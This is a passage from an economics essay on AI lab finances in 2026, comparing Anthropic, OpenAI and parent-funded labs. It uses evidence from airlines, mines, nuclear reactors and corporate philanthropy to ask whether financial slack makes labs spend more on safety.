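Most of Anthropic's reported loss involved no cash payment. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, $94.3 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 and may take ten shares instead of repayment. If the share price rises from $10 to $30, the note is worth $300, and the company records a $200 loss because it now owes something more valuable. The loss results from the company doing well, though the older shareholders give up part of the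 gain.

The operating loss, which leaves out these changes, was $1.3 billion for the nine months. Operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, and Mowshowitz puts $3.9 billion of that in the first half of the year. He also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money, net, in its whole history.

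*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The adjusted margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Even that measure is flattering, because a company that didn't pay its staff in shares would have to pay them more in cash.

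Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long contracts, and had recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation matching, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Alchian and Kessel listed gifts to charity among the things that sheltered managers would buy. The matching may also help recruit people who care about giving, which would make it partly a form of pay. Either way, Anthropic's leaders could commit the equivalent of 12% of the quarter's revenue to something other than running the business.

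Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, puts the proceeds at $81 billion, though one report gives more than $100 billion. Nearly all of the shares came from the company rather than from existing holders. Anthropic planned to sell 97% of them itself, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) from two days before the sale. If the proceeds were $81 billion, Anthropic now has about $210 billion.

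### OpenAI's reluctant investors

OpenAI depends much more on new money.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Cash flow | +$6.6 billion from operations, January to September | −$45 billion expected for 2026 |
| Money held | $132 billion in September, before the flotation | $130 billion |
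| Computing commitments | $895 billion, half of it before 2031 | $750 billion through 2030 |

The two cash flow figures are not quite comparable, because cash flow from operations leaves out spending on buildings and equipment. OpenAI's figures come largely from leaks. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the $130 billion to a source familiar with the company's finances and describes it only as being on the balance sheet, so some of it may not be cash. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports the commitments.

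According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), OpenAI expects to burn roughly 80% more cash in 2026 than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. If OpenAI really has $130 billion to spend, it could continue at this pace for about three years. But Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that a July presentation put the shortfall for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. Even after subtracting the $45 billion for 2026 and the $130 billion it may already have, OpenAI would need to raise at least another $100 billion.

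An 80% overrun could come from managers who count on a rescue or from a lab racing to keep up with rivals. The investors' response is more informative. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reports that some of them reduced their commitments and OpenAI lowered its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. It also accepted a lower valuation, and in early December it still hadn't closed the round. Landymore reports that investors were frustrated by how little they could see of the company's finances. In September, OpenAI had told them that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month before.

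Investors could also put their money elsewhere. Landymore cites an investor with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic who thought Anthropic's flotation had hurt OpenAI more than anyone else. This competition for capital should discipline OpenAI's managers by making them less sure of the next rescue. It does not yet force them to economise, because they can spend what they have already raised.

### Labs with rich parents

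Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division don't have to persuade outside investors, because their parent companies fund them from profits earned mainly on advertising. In 2025, Google's parent Alphabet made a net profit of about $132 billion and Meta made about $60 billion. Much of this is probably rent, since few companies can compete with Google in search or with Meta in social networks. The parent can pass that rent to a lab that earns nothing itself.

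A lab like this has one rich funder, and Dewatripont and Maskin expect soft budgets in that case. The parent can keep paying for a disappointing project for years, as Zuckerberg did with Meta's headsets. But executives at the parent can see much more of what a lab is doing than a venture investor can, so they may spot a bad project before the company has spent much on it. They can also give the money to other divisions or return it to shareholders. The lab's leaders may therefore be under pressure even when the company is not.

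The evidence on this kind of subsidy is mixed. The oil companies Lamont studied seemed to support weak businesses with money from strong ones, but Schnure doubted that the weak businesses had been overspending. An advertising slump would provide a similar test at Google and Meta, as long as their AI work had not caused it. If the companies then cut AI projects they had previously defended as sound investments, advertising profits had probably been paying for some slack.

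### Who gets the rents?

A lab can spend only the part of the rent that it keeps. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar it earned on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI also spends most of its money on them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that in a year when OpenAI took in $13.1 billion, its costs were $34 billion and close to half of them went to Microsoft, so it paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

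Not all of this is rent, because suppliers have to pay for buildings, electricity and chips. But Anthropic's purchases of short-term computing suggest that scarcity lets them charge well above cost. Suppose the capacity that cost $5 billion would have cost $3 billion under a long contract. The extra $2 billion would then be more than three times the quarter's operating loss. The chip designer Nvidia has in recent years kept over 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. That also suggests a large rent, though some of the money pays for research.

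This division can change quickly. A December headline on The Information's site mentions unsold servers and falling rental rates. If computing becomes cheap, labs could keep more of what they earn, unless competition makes them pass the savings on to customers. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Google pays less of the rent to outsiders than most labs do because it designs its own chips.

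Early shareholders may already have taken much of whatever rent remains. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 paid for the profits the market expected the company to make. If the company makes those profits, this buyer gets an ordinary return, because most of the rent has already gone to the founders, employees and early investors through the rise in the share price. Later shareholders therefore won't regard high profits as a surplus that managers may give away.

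Some suppliers are also investors, which makes a lab's budget softer because a supplier that owns shares has more reason than an ordinary investor to keep a struggling lab going. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Google owns part of Anthropic. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, while Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If the funder in the earlier example also made a profit of 3 by selling supplies to the project, it would pay another 10 to finish a project that returned only 8, because it would get back 11 in total.

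Amazon protected itself to some extent by paying in stages. It paid $5 billion immediately and made the other $20 billion depend on milestones. The milestones will discipline managers only if a badly run lab would miss them. A milestone for the amount of computing Anthropic buys, for example, would reward size even if Anthropic spent the money badly.

### Does a large computing bill leave any room?

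Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases in the first version of the company's filing. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before 2031. That averages roughly $105 billion a year. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October. The $210 billion in hand would cover less than half of what is due before 2031, so most of the money must come from customers or new investors.

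These computing contracts resemble the debt that Jensen recommended as a cure for waste, because both commit managers to fixed payments. But debt payments return money to investors, whereas payments for computing make the firm bigger. The contracts may therefore stop managers from idling but still commit them to empire-building.

The contracts also bind Anthropic to less than their total value. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments either can be terminated or depend on conditions not yet met. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes one contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore bound to pay about $3.75 billion at any time, a twelfth of the headline amount. But SpaceX uses the same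 computing centres for its competing Grok models, as the passage from its filing quoted by Willison (2026) shows, so it could also use the exit clause to take the capacity back.

Managers who can't get out of a contract for computers can still decide how to use them. Suppose a lab has paid for 100 units of capacity and its customers need 80. Using the other 20 costs only what the lab could have earned by renting them out or by training a better model sooner. If demand is weak and rental prices are low, the lab's leaders could give the spare capacity to research they care about, including safety research, at almost no cost to profit. When computing is scarce, the same research takes capacity from paying customers.

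The commitments therefore limit slack most when demand is high enough to use all the machines but revenue doesn't easily pay the bill. Anthropic is roughly in this position in late 2026. Its managers have enough reserves for a year or two of freedom over timing, but would have trouble defending a large permanent increase in spending that brought in no revenue.

### Would the government step in?

A lab's budget would be softer if its lenders expected the government to rescue it. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for computing. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House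 adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major frontier labs and others would replace any that failed.

There is a plausible case for government loan guarantees. If a country would benefit from more computing capacity than private lenders will finance, perhaps for defence or scientific research, the government might reasonably bear some of the risk. A guarantee can also be valuable to the borrower even if the government never pays out. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of loans from 12% to 6%, the company would save $6 billion a year.

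The objection is that lenders with a guarantee have little reason to check how the borrower uses the money. German savings banks provide some evidence. Reint Gropp and two co-authors found that these banks cut off their riskiest borrowers after a 2001 decision to remove the banks' state guarantees. Banks differ from AI labs in many ways, but lenders to a lab would have the same reason to become careless if their loans were guaranteed.

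Sacks's refusal is most believable if one lab fails because of its own mistakes. Rivals could then hire its staff and take over its data centres, and the government would have little reason to save it. If demand for AI fell everywhere, several labs might fail together, along with suppliers and lenders who had relied on their contracts. The government would then be like the funder in the earlier example, who had good reason to promise not to pay but also to pay in the end. Dewatripont and Maskin add that a funder that cares about society as a whole is even more likely to rescue a bad project, because it counts benefits that a bank would ignore, such as saved jobs.

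A rescue need not save the managers, however. The government could keep the data centres running while shareholders lost their money and a new owner took over. Managers who ran a lab badly would then still have reason to fear failure.

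## In other industries, do firms with more room spend more on safety?

A rich parent company or a government guarantee can shelter managers by giving them money to spend and by protecting them from the consequences of running the company badly. These two kinds of shelter may affect safety in opposite directions. Suppose a factory's old press needs a new guard that costs $200,000 and will save $300,000 over five years in compensation claims and lost working time. A company with cash in the bank buys it, but one that has used up its credit and must pay wages on Friday may not. The press also needs a check every morning, which costs almost nothing but means holding up production and arguing with the foreman. A manager who would lose the job after a serious injury insists on the check, but one whom nobody can dismiss may skip it.

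Money should therefore improve safety that a firm has to buy, and protection should weaken safety that takes managers' effort. Real events often change both money and protection at once, so no single industry gives a clean test.

### Airlines with thin profits

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens. An airline whose margin was one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

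Good managers might both make money and keep aircraft safe, which would produce this pattern even if money had no effect on safety. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, the link became stronger.

The effect came mostly from the smaller airlines in the sample. For them, the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the safety regulator may watch them more closely and leave them less freedom to cut corners.

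The main weakness is that accidents are rare. The average airline had about 1.3 a year, and a fatal one every six years. The main estimate falls just short of statistical significance, and the accident data alone are not enough to show that small airlines differ from large ones. Rose also looked at less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986. These showed a clear difference by size, but they depend on what airlines chose to report.

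Peter Madsen later found a different pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. BYU, Madsen's university, reports that accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target. For every 10% by which profit missed or beat the target, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. If that is right, being close to the target was more dangerous than having little money. An airline just short of its target can reach it by saving a little on maintenance, but one far below it has less to gain from doing so.

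### Cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied a much larger sample, about 25,000 workplaces owned by 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt was higher by an amount equal to 22% of its assets, injuries per hour worked rose by 5.6% the following year. Jensen's theory could have predicted fewer injuries, since pressure from debt might make managers run their plants more efficiently and safely. Debt may instead have led companies to cut some worthwhile spending.

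Companies in trouble may borrow more and also have more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows their estimates for a one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow, about 15% of a company's assets.

| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Less certain when comparing workplaces within the same industry |
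| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Those with large debts falling due | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury rates were already on different trends |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers with other businesses | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 companies affected |

The actual changes in cash were much smaller than one standard deviation, and the tax holiday reduced injuries by only about 2.4%. None of the three tests is convincing alone, but they cover largely different companies and all link more cash to fewer injuries. In the two tests where Cohn and Wardlaw checked, the effect was stronger at companies with more debt. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) adds that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs.

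Such cuts can cost a company more than they save. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a company about $99,000, partly because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs. But the savings from safety come slowly, and a manager defending the budget can't show which accidents it prevented.

Extra money also tends to arrive when a firm is busy. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose when world metal prices went up. Stopping work to fix a hazard costs a mine more when its ore is worth more. Shocks that only added to a mine's cash reduced injuries. A boom gives managers both more money for safety and a stronger reason not to stop work for it, and in these mines the second effect was usually larger.

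### Investors who want results this quarter

A company can have plenty of money and still be under pressure, because its investors expect a certain profit. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined 868 American companies between 2002 and 2011. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel put the gap at 5 to 15%.

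Among companies that narrowly met earnings forecasts, injuries were more common where managers had cut optional spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Caskey and Ozel add that the link between narrowly meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's workers' compensation costs more, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to have taken fewer risks with safety when injuries cost the company more.

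Something else could have caused both the profits and the injuries in that study. A late rush of orders, for example, could lift a company just over its forecast while exhausting its workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, especially where the company's own governance was weak. Analysts may discourage carelessness in general while still setting forecasts that managers strain to meet.

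*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) used data on 4,257 American coal mines to study what changed when a mine's owner went public or a listed company bought the mine. Output per hour rose by 13.2%. Safety violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, while more dangerous violations did not increase significantly. Deaths rose by about one a year for every ten mines, more than four times the average rate in the sample. Managers of listed mines apparently accepted more small risks in return for higher output, and some of those risks led to deaths.

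These changes occurred only in years when coal prices were falling. A private mine's owner knows when the coal price caused a bad year, but shareholders of a listed company find it harder to tell bad luck from bad management, so its managers have more reason to push for extra production. The changes were also limited to mines near the company's headquarters, where private owners had often lived among the miners. Those owners may have cared about their neighbours' safety or dreaded facing them after an accident.

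Mines do not come under listed ownership at random, and only 68 of the 1,411 owners in the sample were ever listed. A sale may also bring in new managers and working methods, which could change safety whether or not the buyer is listed. Gilje and Wittry found no sign that safety was already getting worse before ownership changed. They also cite research by Cohn and others that found workplaces became safer after private equity firms bought listed companies. Their 2022 revision still reports that safety deteriorates under public ownership, but no longer describes the decline as "dramatic".

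The evidence from mines and from companies chasing profit forecasts suggests that protecting managers from investors could make workers safer. The manager who skips the morning check would lead us to expect the opposite. The difference lies in what managers fear, since fear of missing a forecast encourages them to spend less on safety and fear of an accident encourages them to spend more. In nuclear power, the fear of losing money and the fear of an accident were nearly the same.

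### Reactors that lost their protection

For decades, regulated monopolies owned all of America's commercial nuclear reactors. Like the utilities Alchian and Kessel described, these companies gained little from being well run. If a reactor broke down, the utility ran a more expensive plant instead, and customers paid the difference. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold or transferred 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers that sold power at market prices. Many people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

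Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. The study measured safety by unplanned emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four measures improved at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

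Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the sold reactors also produced about 10% more electricity, mainly because outages became fewer and shorter. The extra hours of operation could have led to more accidents by giving the reactors more opportunities to go wrong.

Hausman explains the result by what an outage costs the owner. A large plant with two reactors can produce 2,000 megawatt-hours an hour. Using figures from Davis and Wolfram, that electricity sells for about $120,000 and takes about $14,000 of fuel. Most other costs continue when the plant is shut, so

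cost of an outage ≈ hours shut × $106,000.

A ten-day shutdown costs a plant's independent owner about $25 million, not counting repairs. Suppose an extra inspection costs $1 million and removes a 10% chance of such a shutdown. The inspection saves the independent owner $2.5 million on average, so it is worth paying for. A regulated utility that can pass the cost of the outage to its customers saves almost nothing, and its managers may skip the inspection to avoid the trouble. In this example, the owner who cares only about profit runs the safer plant.

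The evidence that deregulation made reactors safer is weaker than the evidence that it raised their output. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed the rise in output. But Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller fall in emergency shutdowns. The fall was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). Neither side found that safety got worse.

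The sales also changed things other than the owners' protection. They transferred many reactors to a few large companies, which may have had more expertise. The new owners also earned large operating profits, because nuclear plants cost much less to run than the coal and gas plants they competed with. They therefore had more money for maintenance as well as more reason to do it. But the old utilities could charge maintenance to their customers, so a lack of money probably had not limited how much they did.

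### When would the same be true of AI?

A company has a financial reason to prevent only the harm it will pay for. An AI lab whose service breaks down loses sales, much as the owner of an idle reactor does, so pressure for profit should make its service more reliable. If a criminal uses the lab's model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on patients who may never have dealt with the lab. Money could still help prevent such attacks, but only if the lab's leaders wanted to spend it on that.

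Even nuclear owners do not pay for the worst accidents in full, because the law limits their liability. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the cover then required by law at about $660 million. Suppose a disaster would do $50 billion of damage to the public, and a $1 million repair would reduce its probability by one in 10,000. The repair is worth $5 million to the public. If the owner would lose a $2 billion plant and pay another $660 million, the repair is worth only about $266,000 to the owner, who will not pay for it voluntarily. Hausman therefore thought that nuclear plants would always need strict safety rules. The improvement at the sold reactors also depended on a regulator that could shut a dangerous plant, so that owners could lose income from a hazard before anyone got hurt. Without a similar threat, a lab may lose nothing from taking a risk until an accident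 happens.

A lab will also feel little pressure over risks that outsiders can't see. Gilje and Wittry cite a study which found that mines became safer and less productive after American law required their listed owners to include safety records in financial reports. Gilje and Wittry also found that when the government moved inspectors' offices further away, violations rose at listed mines but not at private ones. Hazards in a mine are relatively easy to inspect. If a lab shortens its testing before a release, customers and shareholders may not notice, so investors might reward the earlier release without knowing that the lab had tested less.

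Finally, companies can learn from accidents only when accidents happen. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* reports that in the second year after a mine disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state were 18 to 80% lower, while productivity was 11% lower. Nuclear operators learned from less serious events. A study of more than 25,000 incident records from 1985 to 1998, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that monthly incidents fell by 12% after plants began to analyse systematically how accidents might develop.

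AI labs also have many small failures to study, but a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, a lab has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and if it is 0.1%, a 99% chance. After ten years without a disaster, managers can hardly tell which risk they are running, although one is ten times the other. Small failures are a useful guide only if they have the same causes as large ones. Hausman had to assume that fires and emergency shutdowns become more common when the risk of a nuclear disaster rises. A similar assumption is harder to defend for AI, because a lab could teach its model to make fewer everyday mistakes without making it any less useful to someone planning an attack.

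## Is AI safety work a duty managers avoid or an amenity they enjoy?

AI safety work includes both publishing clever papers and holding back a finished model because a test looked worrying. Managers with slack may do more of the first, which pleases a lab's researchers and impresses its visitors, and less of the second, which pleases hardly anyone.

In the hopeful argument for sheltering labs, safety is a single thing that money buys. Five conditions must hold for the argument to work. The lab must earn rents and keep them instead of passing them on to customers, suppliers or staff. The people who control the lab must be free to direct the money, and they must choose to spend it on safety. The spending must then make accidents less likely.

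A lab's rent can be lost at each stage before it pays for useful safety work. Suppose a lab earns a rent of $10 billion and loses half of it to chip suppliers and expensive researchers. If its leaders can freely direct a fifth of what remains and spend a tenth of that on safety, safety gets $100 million, or 1% of the rent. If half of that goes to useless projects, $50 million does some good. Doubling the rent would double the useful spending, but so would persuading the leaders to spend a fifth on safety instead of a tenth.

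### Why people expect shelter to help

The fear that labs will race each other gives the argument much of its appeal. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the level of safety it chooses, which runs from 0 to 1, and the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus its safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures its enmity towards rivals. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, they all settle on

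safety = μ ÷ (e × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1,

where μ is the highest capability a team could have. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If μ and e are both 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and five run a 60% risk.

More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

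In this model, the only drawback of taking precautions is that they slow a team down. Nobody finds them tedious, so a team with no rivals would take all of them, whereas Hicks's monopolist might skip some because they are a nuisance. The model supports the idea that teams would be safer with fewer or friendlier rivals. But the teams have no money to spend, so it gives no reason to think that richer labs would be safer.

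Shleifer (2004) supplied that reason in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, which assumed that ethical conduct is a normal good, meaning something people buy more of as they get richer. Suppose a factory owner dislikes child labour but competes with factories that use it. Their lower costs push down the price, the owner's income falls, and he becomes less willing to pay extra to avoid child labour. On this account, protests might persuade Nike to avoid child labour, because its brand earns rents, but would have little effect on a subcontractor that barely survives. Public pressure on companies to serve a wider purpose should likewise work best where they have profits to give up.

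In Hermalin's model, executives chose more comfort when they expected to earn more, for the same reason. If acting on conscience and comfort are both normal goods, managers will spend some of their rents on each, but we can't tell from the theory which will grow faster.

Shleifer also doubted that wealth gives much protection. Even the richest American universities compete hard for professors and students, so he thought they could at best delay becoming more commercial. Labs that compete for a few famous researchers may be in a similar position.

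### Papers, locks and delays

Some safety work brings rewards that people would seek without any pressure. A paper on how a model works internally builds its authors' reputations and helps the lab recruit. A leader who funds such research gets the pleasure that Alchian and Kessel's sheltered managers got from company gifts to science.

Other safety work is harder to enjoy. Postponing a launch disappoints customers and the colleagues who built the product. Good security slows researchers down every day and has no visible result when it works. Testers may have to try the same attack hundreds of times with small changes. Admitting a fault invites bad headlines and perhaps a lawsuit.

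Many safety projects include both work that people enjoy and work they would rather avoid. A researcher who finds a new way to break a model gets a good story and possibly a paper, but gets neither for checking each later version for the same flaw. People also differ in what they enjoy. A security engineer may love designing access controls, but the manager who has to make everyone use them probably won't enjoy doing so.

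Rewarding safety work can tilt it further towards the visible kind. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their effort between tasks, some easier to measure than others. A bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. An employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure one task well and the worker responds strongly to bonuses. Suppose a safety team with 100 working days would spend 50 on research papers and 50 on checking products if it received no bonus. If a bonus for each paper moves the split to 80 and 20, the lab can announce more safety research while checking its products less.

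The same reasoning is an argument for sheltering the whole lab. Investors can see revenue and launch dates but mostly can't see testing, so strong pressure over the first two takes effort away from testing, and weaker pressure might restore some of it. That would fit the coal mines that became more dangerous under listed owners. But weaker pressure helps only if somebody at the lab is willing to check models without being pushed, perhaps from professional pride; otherwise, everyone just works less.

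### A bigger budget and a skipped check

A manager can fund safety research generously and still be careless about checking. Suppose a lab's manager can freely direct all of the lab's rents and always gives 20% of them to safety research. If rents rise from 10 to 100, research funding rises from 2 to 20.

The manager can also check each new model carefully. This costs 1 in time and trouble and lowers the risk of an accident by five percentage points. Losing the job would cost the manager 100, so

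benefit of checking = fall in accident risk × chance of dismissal after an accident × 100.

If half of all accidents lead to dismissal, the manager's benefit from checking is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, and the manager checks. If shelter cuts the chance of dismissal after an accident to 10%, the benefit falls to 0.5 and the manager stops checking. Outsiders see a safety budget ten times as large, but the lab is safer only if the extra 18 spent on research lowers the risk by more than the five points that the manager no longer removes.

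A manager's conscience can make up for the lost fear of dismissal. If an accident would distress the manager as much as losing 10, apart from any effect on the job, the benefit of checking rises by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, back to exactly 1. A manager for whom the distress was equivalent to losing slightly more than 10 would keep checking, and one for whom it was equivalent to losing more than 20 would do so even with no risk of dismissal.

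A manager with money to spend can also pay someone else to do some duties, such as tedious testing. But if the tester finds a serious flaw, somebody still has to postpone the launch and face the people who promised the product to customers. The manager can avoid that only by giving a safety officer the power to stop the launch, and a manager who wants a quiet life may not want an officer with that power.

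Rents and protection from dismissal need not come together. If a lab gets rich while its investors can still dismiss its leaders, it would gain the safety research and the leaders would remain accountable. But if a lab is short of money and nobody can remove its founders, it would lose that accountability and gain nothing in return.

### Doing good with other people's money

Good works at ordinary companies offer a rough test of the amenity view. If managers fund them for their own satisfaction, they should fund less when it costs them more. *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (Cheng, Hong and Shue, 2013) tested this using social responsibility ratings, which took the number of a company's strengths minus the number of its faults in five areas, including the environment and the treatment of employees.

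In 2003, the United States cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%. Executives who owned shares could keep 85 cents of each dollar paid out to them instead of 65, so spending the company's money on good causes cost them more. Executives with almost no shares had little reason to react, and those with large stakes should have had little unprofitable spending of this kind left to cut. Cheng and colleagues therefore expected spending on good causes to fall most at companies whose executives held moderate stakes.

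They found that pattern among 503 large companies. By 2004, ratings in the middle group had fallen by 0.22 standard deviations more than in the group whose executives owned the most, and the gap grew to 0.29 by 2006. Ratings in the middle group had also fallen by 0.14 standard deviations more by 2004 than in the group whose executives owned the least, though this difference was less certain and shrank to 0.10 by 2006.

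The incentive looks too small to have caused this. In the middle group, the top five executives typically owned 0.3% of their company between them. For every $10 million the company spent on good causes, the tax cut raised their combined loss from $19,500 to $25,500. Even in the group with the largest stakes, the top five typically owned about 2%, so they still had plenty of reason to be generous with shareholders' money.

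Their other test is more convincing. It compared companies where shareholders narrowly approved a corporate governance proposal with companies where they narrowly rejected one. Luck largely decides votes that close, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. In the year of the vote, responsibility ratings grew by about a third of a standard deviation less where the proposal had passed, so managers apparently did less good when shareholders gained influence.

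*Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (Cheng, Hong and Shue, 2023), the published version, adds that companies in the middle group also rose in value relative to the others after the tax cut. Both versions concern the last dollar spent, so a company can profit from most of its good works and still have managers who spend more on them than shareholders would like.

Donations show more directly what managers choose for themselves. Masulis and Reza (2014), in *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy*, studied Fortune 500 companies between 1997 and 2006. About two in three gave to charities with ties to their chief executive. Companies gave more when the chief executive had more connections to charities, and less when the chief executive owned more of the company. They also often gave to causes their independent directors supported, and those that did tended to pay their chief executives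 unusually well, so some of the giving may have helped keep the board friendly.

Masulis and Reza (2022), in *Private Benefits of Corporate Philanthropy*, found that a company's donations fell significantly after a hedge fund bought a large stake in it. The amenity view predicts this effect of outside pressure. They think donations differ from other responsible conduct because managers can choose who benefits. Other research had found that a record of responsible conduct helped companies keep investors' trust during a financial crisis, but they found that companies that had donated more did worse than the market.

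Leaders who fund safety for their own satisfaction may likewise favour the projects and people they like. A lab could spend heavily on a founder's favourite theory of how to control AI while its security team is understaffed. This would weaken the last link of the chain, because the lab would spend more on safety without becoming much safer.

The finance researchers regard such spending as a problem because shareholders pay for it. But the same spending could be welcome when a danger mostly threatens outsiders. Shareholders who will not bear the losses from a disaster would choose too little protection, so leaders who spend more than shareholders want may come closer to what the public needs. The evidence from donations supports part of the hopeful argument, since managers whom shareholders watch less closely do seem to spend more on causes they care about.

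Extra money seems to matter as well as weak supervision. A study of over 2,800 American companies between 1992 and 2016 found that when states cut corporate taxes, companies did more for their employees, customers, communities and the environment (Nanyang Technological University, 2025). The researchers think companies have to fund such projects with their own cash because outside investors are reluctant to finance them. If cash were the only factor, companies would also have cut back when taxes rose, but they did not. They seem reluctant to withdraw commitments they have made. A lab that started a safety programme in a good year might therefore keep it in a bad one.

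### When customers pay for safety

Managers may do some safety work without slack or fear, because customers want it, and competition can then increase it. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $10 million a year and matters to the banks that use its model. If the banks can easily move to a rival, the safeguard preserves $15 million of profit that the lab would otherwise lose, so the lab pays for it. If the lab is sheltered because no rival has a good enough model, most of the banks will stay anyway. The safeguard then preserves only $5 million, so the lab does not pay for it.

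Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that American manufacturers did more in the name of social responsibility when large cuts in import tariffs between 1992 and 2005 exposed them to new foreign competition. Flammer concluded that they were trying to stand out from their foreign rivals.

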